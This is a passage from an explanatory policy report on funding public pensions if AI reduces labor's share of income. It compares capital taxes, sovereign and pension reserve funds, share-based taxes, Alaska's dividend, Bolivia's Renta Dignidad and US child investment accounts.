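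Both amendments failed, but their sponsors' idea has made progress. According to the Assemblée nationale, Socialist deputies proposed raising the CSG on capital income to pay for suspending the French pension reform, and they expected the suspension to cost €1.7 billion in 2027. In December 2025 parliament raised the rate on some capital income from 9.2 to 10.6 percent, according to the personal finance blogger @rprasanth_kumar (2025). This was easy because the CSG already applied to all income, so legislators had to change only one number.

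### Whether contributions create an earned right

The main political argument for payroll contributions is that people defend a pension they have paid for. In the summer of 1941 Luther Gulick, an expert on public administration, told President Roosevelt that the payroll tax had been a mistake. According to Gulick's record of the conversation, in the Social Security Administration's *Luther Gulick Memorandum re*, Roosevelt conceded the economic point but said the contributions gave people a legal, moral and political right to their pensions, so that "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program."

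Paying into Social Security gives workers only a weak legal right to benefits. In 1960 the US Supreme Court allowed the government to stop paying Ephram Nestor, a deported former Communist who had paid into the program for 19 years, and held that workers have no property right in future benefits. Political protection for benefits has been much stronger, though Congress still raised the full retirement age in 1983.

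Germany's constitution protects pension rights as property if they rest substantially on a person's own contributions, and the courts count the employer's half as part of these. Replacing the employer's half with a levy on value added would therefore probably weaken the protection, according to *Einführung einer Wertschöpfungsabgabe zur Finanzierung der Sozialversicherung* (2025), by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages). The research service does not conclude that the change would be unconstitutional. It notes that since 1987 the Constitutional Court has allowed social insurance to charge companies that sell artists' work, even on fees they pay to artists outside the scheme.

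Pensions funded from general taxation have also lasted, for well over a century in Denmark and New Zealand. The Manhattan Institute's *Why Is Social Security Regressive?* argues that Americans strongly supported generous help for the elderly poor at every stage of Social Security's history, and that the program did not need to favor the middle class to win support. New Zealand's experience suggests that governments can still change the terms of tax-financed pensions. From 1985 to 1998 it taxed better-off pensioners more heavily to recover part of their pensions, and from 1992 it raised the pension age from 60 to 65 in less than a decade.

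Roosevelt's argument would also be weaker if many people could no longer find work. Someone who never earned a wage could not earn a pension through contributions, however strong the right to one was for those who had contributed. A government could keep workers' contributions as the basis of their individual claims and replace only the employers' half with other taxes, as the Austrian proposals would do. It would then need a separate tax-financed pension for people with few or no contributions.

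### American proposals

Most American proposals to raise more money for Social Security would keep the payroll tax and raise the cap on taxable earnings. Gradually raising the cap to cover 90 percent of earnings would close 22 percent of the program's 75-year deficit, or 28 percent if the newly taxed earnings did not count toward benefits, according to actuaries' estimates cited by INET. Other proposals would tax all earnings above $250,000. Taxing earnings without counting them toward benefits would raise more money but weaken the link between taxes and pensions that supports the idea of a pension as an earned right.

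Removing the cap would offer limited protection against a falling labor share. About 83 percent of earnings are below the cap, so taxing all earnings would enlarge the tax base by about a fifth. That would make up for a fall in the labor share from 50 to about 42 percent, but not to 35 percent. It would also make Social Security depend more on highly paid lawyers, software developers and other professionals whose work AI might take over. INET adds that the added tax would fall mainly on high-earning professionals, while private equity and hedge fund managers who receive capital gains would still pay almost nothing.

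A bill from Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren would tax the investment income of high earners at 12.4 percent and give the money to Social Security. Congress already taxes such income at 3.8 percent, but that revenue goes to the general budget. Under the bill, Social Security would collect money directly from capital income for the first time, and its revenue could grow if AI raised profits. That revenue would also fluctuate with the stock market, since people pay tax on capital gains only when they sell. The program would need larger reserves to get through a crash.

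### Investment and mobile capital

ITIF, which considers a collapse of the labor share implausible, also warns that higher taxes on capital would in the meantime reduce investment in AI infrastructure and in research, which many companies fund from retained profits. American semiconductor companies, for example, spend 17.7 percent of revenue on research and development. The Swiss government took a similar view after a parliamentary request in 2017. It saw no need to change how it financed social insurance, and said that if money ran short, it would rather use existing taxes on consumption, labor and capital income than new ones that might limit productivity.

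This is a good argument against taxing robots, computers or ordinary investment returns early, and Korinek and Lockwood largely agree with it. It does not apply to a consumption tax and applies much less to a well-designed tax on rents. A government could also avoid acting on an uncertain forecast by passing a law under which VAT and the pension subsidy would rise only if taxable payroll fell behind GDP by a set amount, which would never happen if ITIF is right.

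Capital income is also the easiest base to move abroad. In the table, a 10 percent tax on capital income raises 5 percent of GDP after the labor share has fallen. If companies moved a fifth of that income to other countries, the rate would have to rise to 12.5 percent to raise the same amount, which would give the remaining companies more reason to leave. Schratzenstaller and colleagues raise the same concern about a levy on value added, because multinational companies can move profits much more easily than payroll. Ieong and colleagues note that countries that import their AI may be unable to tax much of the profit from the start.

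People usually consume where they live, and land cannot move, so small countries could rely on taxes on consumption and land even if their neighbors did not cooperate. Heavy taxes on AI profits would work better if many countries imposed them together, and Korinek and Lockwood call international coordination crucial. A country that cannot tax foreign AI companies can still buy shares in them and receive some of their profits as dividends.

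## Pension reserve funds and sovereign wealth funds

A government that owns shares receives part of the income from capital without taxing it. Several countries have built large public funds that hold shares, and some use them to support pensions. But a fund would have to be enormous to replace a payroll tax, and most governments would need decades to build even part of one.

### Three kinds of public fund

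US Social Security's trust funds hold Treasury securities, so one part of the government owes money to another. When Social Security cashes in $100 billion of these bonds, the Treasury has to tax more, borrow more or spend less on something else. The bonds allow Social Security to pay full benefits without a new law, but they offer little protection against a falling labor share, which would reduce the Treasury's revenue too.

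A pension reserve fund holds market assets, such as shares, property and corporate bonds, to pay future public pensions. Canada and New Zealand have such funds. A sovereign wealth fund can own the same assets, but the government may use the returns for any public purpose. Norway's fund helps pay for the general budget, while Alaska's also pays residents a yearly dividend. Both kinds of fund earn income from companies, tenants and borrowers, so their income can grow when capital's share of income rises.

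A fund's assets matter more than its name. Spain's pension reserve fund ended up almost entirely in Spanish government bonds, which made it much like the American trust funds.

### How large a fund Social Security would need

The Congressional Research Service puts Social Security's cost in 2026 at $1,696.8 billion. If a fund paid out 4 percent of its value each year (its draw rate), it would need to be this large to cover the whole cost:

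$1.697 trillion ÷ 0.04 = $42.4 trillion

Social Security expects to end 2026 with reserves of about $2.36 trillion, so the fund would have to be 18 times as large. All listed American companies were worth $78.7 trillion at the end of September, according to Siblis Research's *Total market value of the U.S. stock market*. If the fund held only American shares, it would own 54 percent of them.

A fund of $42.4 trillion would equal roughly 130 percent of US GDP. Pension assets in the Netherlands, Australia and Switzerland already exceed that share of GDP, so reaching that size is possible. But those countries needed decades of saving through employers to do it.

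Even a fund of $42.4 trillion might be too small. Norway's fund has earned 4.51 percent a year since 1998 after inflation and costs, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments*. An American fund that earned the same and paid out 4 percent a year would grow by only about half a percent a year, while pension costs would tend to grow with the economy. If the economy grew 1.7 percent a year, the fund could pay out only about 2.8 percent a year and still keep up. It would then have to start at about $60 trillion, more than three-quarters of the value of all listed American companies.

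A partial fund is more realistic. The table shows how long the government would have to save, assuming the fund earns 4.5 percent a year after inflation, the economy grows by 1.7 percent, Social Security's cost stays at 5.3 percent of GDP, and the fund pays nothing out until it reaches its target.

| Part of the cost the fund could pay at a 4% draw rate | Size needed (% of GDP) | Years if the government saves 0.5% of GDP a year | Years at 1% | Years at 2% |
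|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 13 | 20 | 11 | 6 |
| A quarter | 33 | 38 | 24 | 14 |
| Half | 66 | 57 | 38 | 24 |
| All | 133 | 78 | 57 | 38 |

One percent of GDP is about $320 billion a year, as much as a payroll tax increase of 2.9 percentage points would raise. Congress would need this money in addition to what it needs to close Social Security's existing gap. If Congress started in 2027, the fund could pay a quarter of Social Security's cost from about 2051. A new fund would therefore do little for pensions if AI reduced the labor share within five or ten years.

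In the earlier worked example, where 30 percent of jobs disappear over 20 years, the pension scheme falls short by 3 percent of GDP. A fund worth 75 percent of GDP could cover that shortfall at a 4 percent draw rate. At the returns and growth assumed in the table, a government saving 1 percent of GDP a year would have had to start building it about 40 years earlier.

A government that started buying now would also pay high prices. Peck (2026) calculates in *The Buffett indicator is flashing a massive warning* that American shares were worth a record 238.4 percent of GDP in the second quarter of 2026. Corporate profits have reached a record 13 percent of GDP, which justifies some of the increase in share values as long as profits stay that high.

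### Ways to acquire the assets

Someone has to give something up for a public fund to own shares. The main methods differ in who that is.

| Where the assets come from | Who bears the cost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Oil, gas or other resource income | Citizens who could have had lower taxes or more public services | Norway |
| Higher contributions or budget surpluses | Workers and taxpayers at the time | Canada, New Zealand |
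| Borrowing | Future taxpayers, if the investments earn less than the interest | A US Senate proposal |
| Taxes that companies pay in shares | Existing shareholders, including pension savers | Proposals for AI companies |
| Shares in state companies | The government budget, which loses the dividends | China |

Moving Social Security's current reserves into shares would also involve borrowing. The Treasury would have to repay the trust funds' bonds in cash, and because it runs a large deficit, it would raise the cash by selling new bonds to the public.

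### Norway: oil money invested abroad

Norway has the largest sovereign wealth fund in the world. It was worth NOK 22,014 billion at the end of September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026), or about NOK 3.9 million per inhabitant. The fund returned 15.1 percent in 2025 and 9.4 percent in the first half of 2026, then lost 0.5 percent in the third quarter as rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds.

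By the middle of 2026, Norway's government had paid NOK 6,285 billion of petroleum revenue into its sovereign wealth fund and withdrawn NOK 687 billion. The fund's investments had earned NOK 15,210 billion, more than twice the amount paid in. Under Norway's fiscal guideline, the government should on average spend no more than the fund's expected real return, which it currently estimates at 3 percent. At the fund's present size, that is about NOK 660 billion a year.

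Norway's sovereign wealth fund is officially called the Government Pension Fund Global, but no pensioner has a claim on it and its money goes into the general budget. It still helps Norway pay for pensions, because the income makes the government less dependent on taxing wages.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund invests entirely abroad. If Norwegian companies replaced their staff with American AI, the government would lose tax on the wages, but it would own part of many of the American companies that gained. In mid-2026, shares made up 72.1 percent of the fund and technology companies made up 32.2 percent of those shares, so about 23 percent of the fund was in technology shares. These holdings hedge against a fall in labor's share of income, but they also expose Norway to large losses if technology shares crash. The fund buys shares only in listed companies, so it misses most of what an AI company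 gains in value before it goes public.

Few other countries can copy Norway's method. Its government collects most of the profit from oil and gas fields in its own waters, and it had little debt to repay when it began to save. A country without such resources has to raise the money from taxpayers or lenders.

### Canada and New Zealand: saving before the baby boomers retired

Canada's fund began with a large increase in contributions. In the mid-1990s, actuaries projected that contributions to the Canada Pension Plan would have to rise from less than 6 percent of covered earnings to more than 14 percent by 2030. The federal and provincial governments agreed in 1997 to raise the rate quickly to 9.9 percent, which it reached in 2003, and to have an independent board invest the surplus. Workers paid more than pensions cost at the time so that later workers could pay less.

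The Canada Pension Plan's fund held C$714 billion in March 2025 and had returned 8.3 percent a year over the previous decade. A 4 percent draw would yield about C$29 billion, roughly two-fifths of the benefits the plan paid that year. If Canada's wage bill shrank, the plan would lose contributions like any other, but its income from the fund would not depend on wages. Unlike Norway's fund, Canada's can also buy unlisted companies.

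New Zealand has saved in the same way for the rising cost of its tax-financed pension. Since 2003 the government has paid tax money into the New Zealand Superannuation Fund. A formula sets each year's contribution as a share of GDP. If the government paid that share every year for 40 years, the payments, the existing fund and its returns would together be just enough to cover the pension's expected cost. The fund was worth about NZ$85 billion in June 2025, after earning roughly 10 percent a year since it began. Withdrawing 4 percent of it a year would cover about a seventh of the pension's present cost.

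Both funds did well in a period when share prices rose strongly almost everywhere, so their returns probably overstate what a new fund would earn over the next 20 years. The two funds do show that a rich country without Norway's oil wealth can build a substantial fund if it starts early. Canada completed its large contribution increase about eight years before its first baby boomers turned 65 in 2011, whereas the United States would be starting after most of its baby boomers had retired.

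### China: shares in state companies

China's government already owned much of the economy, so it could put shares into a pension fund without buying them. In 2017 it ordered state companies and financial institutions to transfer 10 percent of the state's holdings to social security. By the end of 2020, 93 centrally owned companies and institutions had transferred stakes worth 1.68 trillion yuan to the National Council for Social Security Fund. Provinces set up their own entities to hold the stakes in local companies.

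The transfers were meant to pay for pension credits that China granted in the 1990s. When it introduced contributory pensions, it credited workers with contributions for their earlier years in state companies, although nobody had paid any. The companies had in effect kept the unpaid contributions, so it was reasonable to make them help fund the pensions.

The council keeps the transferred shares in separate accounts and relies mainly on their dividends for income. It acts as a financial investor and does not help manage the companies. Its main fund, which also receives money from the central budget and the state lottery, held about 3.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2024 and had earned an average of 7.4 percent a year since 2000. The fund's balance is less than half of what China's public pensions cost in a year.

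A transfer like this reserves part of the state's capital income for pensioners. If AI raised the profits of Chinese state companies, pensions would automatically receive some of the gain. The transfer creates no new wealth, because the dividends would otherwise go to the finance ministry or stay with the company. Most rich countries sold their large state companies in the 1980s and 1990s and have much less to transfer.

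### Reserve funds that governments spent early

Ireland set up its National Pensions Reserve Fund in 2001. The law required the government to pay in 1 percent of gross national product every year until 2055 and allowed no withdrawals before 2025. After the country's banks collapsed, parliament changed the law in 2009 so that the finance minister could direct the fund to invest in them. By 2011 the fund had put €20.7 billion into Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland. The rescue that Ireland agreed with the European Union and the International Monetary Fund also included using the fund. In 2014 the government moved what was left into a new fund with a mandate to support business and jobs in Ireland.

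Ireland eventually recovered most of the money by selling its bank shares, but did not return it to a pension reserve. In 2024 it set up a new fund, financed largely by corporate tax from American multinationals.

Other governments have drawn on their reserves early or stopped contributing to them under less pressure. In 2010, France redirected its pension reserve to repaying social security debt, ten years before the fund was due to start paying out. Spain spent almost all of its fund on current pensions before the largest generations had retired, reducing it from €66.8 billion in 2011 to about €5 billion in 2018. New Zealand did not draw on its fund but stopped paying into it from 2009 to 2017.

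In all of these cases, the financial crisis or its aftermath had left the government short of money. Mass displacement by AI could do the same. With tax revenue falling and millions of people needing support, a fund reserved for pensions in 2050 would be an obvious source of cash. Spending it on displaced workers might be the right decision, but it would leave less for their pensions.

### Borrowing to invest: the Cassidy-Kaine plan

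The most prominent American proposal, from Senators Bill Cassidy, a Republican, and Tim Kaine, a Democrat, would have the federal government borrow $1.5 trillion for a fund that would invest in shares and other risky assets for 75 years. Over the same period, the government would also borrow to cover the gap between Social Security's revenue and full benefits, at a cost of $25.1 trillion in today's money. The fund would then repay the first loan with interest and use whatever was left to reduce the rest of the debt.

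Cassidy says the gains could eventually cover as much as 70 percent of Social Security's unfunded obligations (Blake, 2026, *What Trump-Backed $1.5T Plan Could Mean for Social Security Recipients*). He also says President Trump told him he was "all on board", and the Treasury is helping to draft the bill (Blake, 2026, *Social Security update*). But Cassidy is leaving the Senate, and the plan has little chance of passing before the current Congress ends.

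Whether it would work depends on how much more the fund earns than the government pays in interest. In today's money, the fund would be worth:

$1.5 trillion × ((1 + return) ÷ (1 + interest rate))⁷⁵

With a return of 6.5 percent and an interest rate of 2.3 percent, both after inflation, this comes to about $30.6 trillion, enough to repay everything. With a return of 4 percent, it comes to only $5.2 trillion.

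*Can Equity Investments Help Social Security's Finances?* (Chen, Munnell and Aubry, 2026) tested the plan by simulating each case 10,000 times with returns that vary from year to year.

| Average real return on shares | Share of the debt the fund repays in the middle outcome | Chance that it fails to repay everything |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | 57% | 64% |
| 4.0% | 19% | 83% |

The fund usually fails even at 6.5 percent because swings in returns reduce long-run growth. An investment that gains 30 percent one year and loses 20 percent the next has an average annual return of 5 percent, but it grows by only 4 percent in total over the two years. A few extremely lucky outcomes pull up the average, so most outcomes fall below it. Chen and colleagues also tested a case in which so much borrowing raises interest rates and reduces returns to 3.5 percent. In that case, the fund repaid only 21 percent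 of the debt even in an outcome better than 95 percent of the others.

They also point out that if shares kept returning 6.5 percent, the American stock market would be worth more than 13 times GDP by 2100, compared with about twice GDP now. At today's ratio of share values to profits, profits would then have to be about 70 percent of GDP. That could happen only if AI took over most of the economy and the gains went to shareholders. The plan would pay off best when wage-based pensions were in the most trouble, which is an argument for it, but it would probably lose money in more ordinary scenarios.

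Faster growth would not necessarily make the fund much better able to repay its debt. AI might raise the return on shares and the government's interest rate by the same amount, as the Congressional Budget Office's rule of thumb suggests, which would leave the gap between them unchanged.

Marc Goldwein of the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, called the plan "a phony arbitrage game" that creates no new wealth. The group's *A Sovereign Debt Fund Can't Save Social Security* calls it a dangerous gamble. The objection is largely right. When the government borrows $100 to buy $100 of shares, private investors end up with more bonds and fewer shares, and the country owns the same companies as before. Taxpayers take on risk that those investors used to bear, and get the higher average return that goes with it.

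Chen and colleagues prefer to close Social Security's funding gap first, through higher taxes or lower benefits, and then gradually move up to 40 percent of the reserves into shares. If Congress had acted at once and shares returned 4 percent, reserves in the middle outcome would settle at around four times yearly spending, and the program could keep paying full benefits without further changes. If Congress waited until 2034, the reserves would eventually run out because too little money would be left to invest. The approach would have worked much better in the past. With 40 percent in shares from 1984, the trust funds would have held $6.2 trillion in 2024 instead of $2.8 trillion.

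This plan is sounder than Cassidy and Kaine's, but it still gets most of its revenue from the payroll tax. The simulations use official projections in which the labor share recovers, so they do not show what would happen to the reserves if the labor share fell.

### Taxes paid in shares

A government could avoid both borrowing and higher taxes on workers by requiring companies to pay a tax in their own shares. Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $100 each, and the law makes it issue 5 million new ones to a public fund. The company spends no cash and its business is still worth $10 billion, but that value is now divided among 105 million shares. Each is worth about $95.24, so the existing shareholders have lost about $476 million to the fund.

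Dynan and colleagues describe two versions. Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz would have companies that make generative AI hand over shares once, while Mark Garman would have all companies pay in proportion to their capital. The first requires legally defining an AI company, which Dynan and colleagues call a daunting challenge. For example, it is unclear whether a retailer that runs its own AI models would qualify. Garman's version avoids this problem and would also reach companies that profit from using AI, which may earn more than those that sell it.

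A one-time tax on existing shares does little to discourage investment if nobody expected it. If investors thought the government would repeat it, they would treat it like any other tax on capital, and founders might set up their companies elsewhere. As with a higher corporate tax, foreign pension savers would also pay part of it and get nothing back.

Korinek and Lockwood recommend sovereign wealth funds, among other measures, for the period before AI has displaced most labor, because a fund insures the public against uncertainty about how AI will develop. They also list "windfall clauses", in which AI companies promise in advance to share exceptionally large profits, but these promises are voluntary, so a pension system could not safely count on them. ITEP lists compulsory share transfers from large AI companies among the options for Congress, but does not endorse any single tax on AI.

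### Public wealth funds proposed by AI companies

OpenAI suggested a national public wealth fund in an April 2026 policy paper. AI companies would provide part of the initial money, and the fund would pay its returns directly to American citizens (Fortune, 2026). It would hold long-term investments in AI companies and the wider economy. According to The Decoder, the paper names OpenAI among the few companies where the gains from AI might concentrate.

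OpenAI did not say how much it would contribute, and left policymakers and the companies to work out how to start the fund. Futurism criticized the paper for tying people's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry instead of expanding programs that already work. Spreading the money across the whole economy would reduce that risk, but also the fund's gains if AI companies did far better than others.

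The missing amount is the bigger weakness. If AI companies worth $5 trillion in total gave the fund 5 percent of their shares, it would start with $250 billion. Paying out 4 percent a year would provide $10 billion, about $30 for each American or 0.6 percent of Social Security's annual cost. To cover a tenth of that cost at the same rate, the fund would need $4.2 trillion, or 5.4 percent of all listed American shares. AI companies could provide that much only if they became far more valuable or gave away a very large part of their shares.

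### Ownership compared with taxation

A government that taxes profits resembles a part-owner of every company. At the current US corporate tax rate, it takes $21 of every $100 of profit. If a public fund also owned 10 percent of the shares, it would be entitled to $7.90 of the remaining $79, bringing the public's share to $28.90. A corporate tax of 28.9 percent would raise the same amount without a fund.

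This comparison depends heavily on how the government acquired the shares. A tax paid in shares takes wealth from existing owners, just as a higher corporate tax would. If the government buys shares at the market price, the sellers get full value, and the public gains only if the shares return more than whatever the government gave up to buy them. Purchased shares can protect a pension system against a future rise in capital's share of income, but they do not redistribute wealth that investors already have.

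Dynan and colleagues give three reasons why owning shares could be better than taxing profits. A narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax rate, while selling off a public fund would face more legal and political obstacles. People might also see dividends from a fund as their own income rather than as redistribution. Finally, companies work hard to avoid tax but have little reason to avoid paying their shareholders. If the company in the example moved all its profit to a country with no corporate tax, the Treasury would lose its $21, but the fund's claim would grow from $7.90 to $10.

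The third argument is the most convincing, especially for countries that import their AI. The first is harder to accept because the Irish and French governments redirected their pension reserves within about a decade of creating them. A public fund may be well protected against shareholders who want lower taxes but still be easy for a government to divert in an emergency.

Public ownership also brings problems that a tax does not. A fund that bought only listed shares would miss private companies, which are a growing part of the economy. Trammell and Patel, whom Dynan and colleagues cite, report that private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. A fund could invest in such companies early, as Canada's can, but it would be more complicated to run and would sometimes lose money publicly. A corporate tax covers private companies from the start,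 without anyone having to guess which will succeed.

Political control is a harder problem. A fund that votes its shares could push companies to do what the government wants, and officials could steer money to their friends. Dynan and colleagues note that even if Congress set up a passive fund, the safeguards might weaken over time. Chen and colleagues reply that Canada's fund and the US railroad workers' investment trust own shares with little government interference, and that a fund could let outside managers vote its shares or not vote at all. They also report that some experts see a risk of influence once a government owns 10 to 20 percent of the market, while most see a risk only above 50 percent. A modest fund would stay well below these levels, but one that paid for all of Social Security with American shares would exceed both.

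Large holdings could also influence the government. If pensions depended on AI companies' profits, politicians would have a reason to protect those profits, for example by loosening safety rules or tolerating monopolies that kept prices high. Something similar may already be happening without a public fund. Liaquat Ahamed, who has written two books on financial crises, told Peck that the importance of the stock market was part of why the Trump administration pushed for Jensen Huang's return as head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Norway mostly avoids this conflict by investing only abroad. An American fund that did the same would miss most of the leading AI companies.

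If official budget forecasts counted the expected return on shares without allowing for risk, the government could appear to improve its finances just by borrowing to buy shares. Dynan and colleagues warn that Congress might then approve spending or tax cuts that it could not afford if shares returned less than expected. They compare a debt-financed fund with Japan's government, which has for decades held risky assets while owing large debts. Japan could borrow at interest rates close to zero for much of that time, which the United States cannot do now.

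### Starting small or waiting for a trigger

Because nobody knows how much AI will change the labor share, Dynan and colleagues suggest that Congress could start by buying a modest amount of stock and speed up later if capital's share of income rose. Borrowing for small purchases would add little risk, and the institution would already exist when it was needed. If Congress waited for proof, the people who gained most from AI might by then be powerful enough to block a fund.

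Another option is a law under which the fund would start buying shares automatically once capital's share of income passed a set level. This would cost nothing if labor's share did not fall. But investors would probably expect higher profits well before official statistics recorded them, so share prices would already have risen. If prices had doubled by the time the trigger was reached, the same money would buy half as many shares. A trigger works better for a tax, which can collect part of high profits whenever they arrive, than for a fund, which has to buy shares before the profits arrive.

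## Capital dividends and individual capital accounts

A government that owns shares can pay the returns directly to residents, or it can give people investments of their own. Either would provide income that doesn't depend on wages. But a payment to everyone spreads the money across all ages, and an account may be empty by the time its owner retires, so neither automatically replaces a pension.

### How they differ from a pension

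A capital dividend is a regular cash payment to every eligible person out of the returns on publicly owned assets. A basic income also goes to everyone, but the money comes from taxes. An individual capital account holds investments that belong to one person.

| | Source of the money | Who gets it | How long it lasts | Depends on past earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributory pension | Mostly contributions on wages | Retired contributors | For life | Usually |
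| Basic income | Taxes | Everyone | For life, if governments keep paying | No |
| Capital dividend | Returns on public assets | Every eligible resident | For life, but the amount varies | No |
| Individual account | Deposits and their returns | The owner | Until the money runs out | Only if deposits come from pay |

A contributory pension insures people against outliving their savings, because the money saved when some members die early helps pay for those who live longest. It also replaces part of their former earnings. A capital dividend also continues for life, but everyone receives the same amount regardless of age or past earnings. The owner of an individual capital account could spend it at 40, lose it in a bad investment or outlive it.

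### The same money as a pension and as a dividend

In the earlier examples of US benefits, a retiree who had earned the average wage for 35 years got $2,610 a month at 67, and one who had earned half as much got $1,678. With equal numbers of each, the average benefit would be $2,144. About one in 4.8 Americans draws Social Security, so dividing the same money among all Americans, including children, would give each person about $450 a month.

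| Monthly income of | Contributory pension | Flat payment to retirees only | Flat dividend to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired average earner | $2,610 | $2,144 | $450 |
| Retired low earner | $1,678 | $2,144 | $450 |

A flat payment to retirees would help the low earner at the average earner's expense. A dividend to everyone would leave both much poorer in old age, with the low earner losing 73 percent of her pension and the average earner 83 percent. In exchange, a couple with two children would get $1,800 a month, and the retirees would have received the dividend all their lives. Someone who invested the $450 monthly dividend from 25 to 67 at a 5 percent real return would retire with about $730,000, but people without jobs would need the money for rent.

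The dividend would help displaced workers most in the years before retirement. The woman in the earlier example who lost her job at 45 gets nothing from Social Security until she is at least 62, unless she becomes disabled. The dividend would pay her about $119,000 between ages 45 and 67, but after that she would have $450 a month instead of $1,970.

A government could keep its pensions and also pay a dividend, but a large one would be expensive. Dynan and colleagues consider a basic income of $15,000 a year. That would leave someone living alone just under the poverty line, and the average retiree gets over one and a half times as much from Social Security. The basic income would cost over $5 trillion a year, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defense and interest. A public fund paying out 4 percent a year would need $125 trillion to cover it, about 1.6 times the value of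 all listed American companies.

Replacing existing benefits with a basic income would save money but hurt many people who now depend on those benefits. Dynan and colleagues cite research by Hoynes and Rothstein, who found that the change would shift support toward households that have no children, older members or members with a disability.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska's constitution requires the state to put at least 25 percent of its oil royalties and similar mineral revenue into the Permanent Fund. The state has to keep the principal invested, and the income goes to the general budget unless a law directs it elsewhere, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource*. The fund was worth $89.3 billion in April 2026, or about $120,000 per resident.

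Under a formula from the 1980s, Alaska added up the Permanent Fund's realized income over five years, set aside 10.5 percent of the total and divided it among eligible residents, including children. In 2016, after oil revenue had collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money, which cut the dividend from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. The state supreme court ruled in 2017 that the dividend needs a yearly appropriation like other spending.

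Since 2018 the state has drawn about 5 percent of the fund's average value each year, and lawmakers decide how much of that goes to dividends. The old formula is still in state law, and in 2025 it would have produced a dividend more than three times the $1,000 the legislature approved.

| Year | Payment per person | Part labeled energy relief |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | None |
| 2016 | $1,022 | None |
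| 2022 | $3,284 | $662 |
| 2023 | $1,312 | None |
| 2024 | $1,702 | $298 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | None |
| 2026 | $1,200 | $200 |

Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend was the lowest ever when adjusted for inflation, according to Sabbatini's *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*. The Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reports that it still cost $685.3 million, more than any state department except education and health. The fund also pays for 50 to 60 percent of state operations. The newspaper adds that since 2020 lawmakers had approved larger dividends in election years.

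Alaska has no state income tax or general sales tax, so a smaller dividend is the easiest way to find money for schools or health care. But a cut is hard on poor families. Losing $1,000 per person costs a family of four $4,000, which is 10 percent of a $40,000 income but 1 percent of a $400,000 income.

Alaska's dividend does not seem to have reduced employment. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of states that had resembled it before the dividend began in 1982 and found no fall in overall employment, although the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Dynan and colleagues cite this study among several that found modest to moderate effects of unconditional payments on work. They also report Kearney and Mogstad's objection that most of the payments studied were small or made long ago. Alaska's experience is therefore weak evidence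 about the effects of a payment large enough to live on.

The dividend has also reduced poverty. Matthew Berman of the University of Alaska Anchorage found that the effect was substantial but shrinking among rural Alaska Natives, and that children and older people benefited most. The federal poverty line for a family of four in Alaska is about $40,000, so four payments of $1,000 cover about a tenth of it. For a retiree, the 2025 dividend was worth about two weeks of the average Social Security benefit.

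### Bolivia's pension from privatized companies

Bolivia tried to pay old-age pensions directly from company dividends. In the mid-1990s, the government gave private investors half of the shares in its largest state companies, in industries such as oil, electricity and telecommunications, in return for new capital. The state kept an average of 45.8 percent on behalf of the public, according to *The political economy of universal pensions in Bolivia* (Müller, 2016).

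The reformers at first planned to give shares to all adults. They then designed individual accounts that would hold the shares and convert them into retirement benefits at 60. In the end they chose the Bonosol, a simpler yearly payment that older voters would notice at once. From May 1997, shortly before an election, every Bolivian over 65 could collect 1,300 bolivianos (then $248) a year, financed from the companies' dividends.

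From the start, the dividends were too small to cover the payments. The government had expected 295,000 claimants, but 364,261 people claimed, and the private pension funds that managed the shares had to borrow to pay them. The next government stopped the payments in January 1998 and later replaced them with $60 a year. When the Bonosol returned in 2003, the dividends again fell far short. The government made the pension funds buy some of the shares with workers' retirement savings, but gave up after fierce opposition.

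Evo Morales became president in 2006, and his government took back the four companies that had supplied most of the dividends. It promised that pensioners would still get the money, but ministers disagreed over whether the state energy company should invest its profits instead. By mid-2007 the fund had received only $36 million, while the Bonosol cost $100 million a year.

Later that year Morales replaced it with the Renta Dignidad, financed mainly by a tax on oil and gas. He lowered the eligibility age to 60 and raised the annual payment for people without a contributory pension by a third, to 2,400 bolivianos. Regions, municipalities and universities protested because they lost part of the tax revenue. Some profits from state companies still go to the pension, according to HelpAge International's *Redistribution of wealth and old age social protection in Bolivia*.

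The Renta Dignidad now reaches everyone aged 60 or over, while only 20.3 percent of them have a contributory pension, according to HelpAge International's *Bolivia (Plurinational State of)*. That is a considerable achievement in a country where most people work without paying contributions. But gas production has collapsed, and the government is borrowing to keep paying the pension. In September 2026 the Senate approved a $500 million loan from the Inter-American Development Bank, of which $485 million will cover eight months of payments (Hoy Bolivia, *El Gobierno endeuda al país para pagar ocho meses de Renta Dignidad*, 2026). Bolivia has up to 40 years to repay the loan and does not have to start for ten (Chuquimia, *Gobierno destinará $us 500 millones de créditos del BID*, 2026), so today's children will pay for much of it.

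Owning part of a few companies was a poor basis for a fixed pension because profits varied and the companies could reinvest them instead of paying dividends. AI companies might also reinvest their profits for years, so a public fund that held their shares would have to sell some to make regular payments.

### Investment accounts for children

Under a 2025 law, the US Treasury will make a one-time deposit of $1,000 in a "Trump Account" for each eligible child. The IRS (2026) describes the account as a new type of retirement account for minors. The deposit is for US citizens born from 2025 through 2028, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines details for Trump accounts*. Families can add up to $5,000 a year, and the money goes into index funds. Owners generally cannot withdraw it before the year they turn 18. From then on, the usual rules for retirement accounts apply, and early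 withdrawals often carry a penalty.

The Treasury planned to create up to 60 million accounts automatically from October 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump Accounts will automatically be created for up to 60 million kids* (2026). Most of these children are too old for the $1,000 federal deposit. Parents of eligible children still have to take action to get it, as Almazora notes in *Treasury sets auto-enrollment rules for Trump Accounts* (2026), so some of the children who need it most may miss out.

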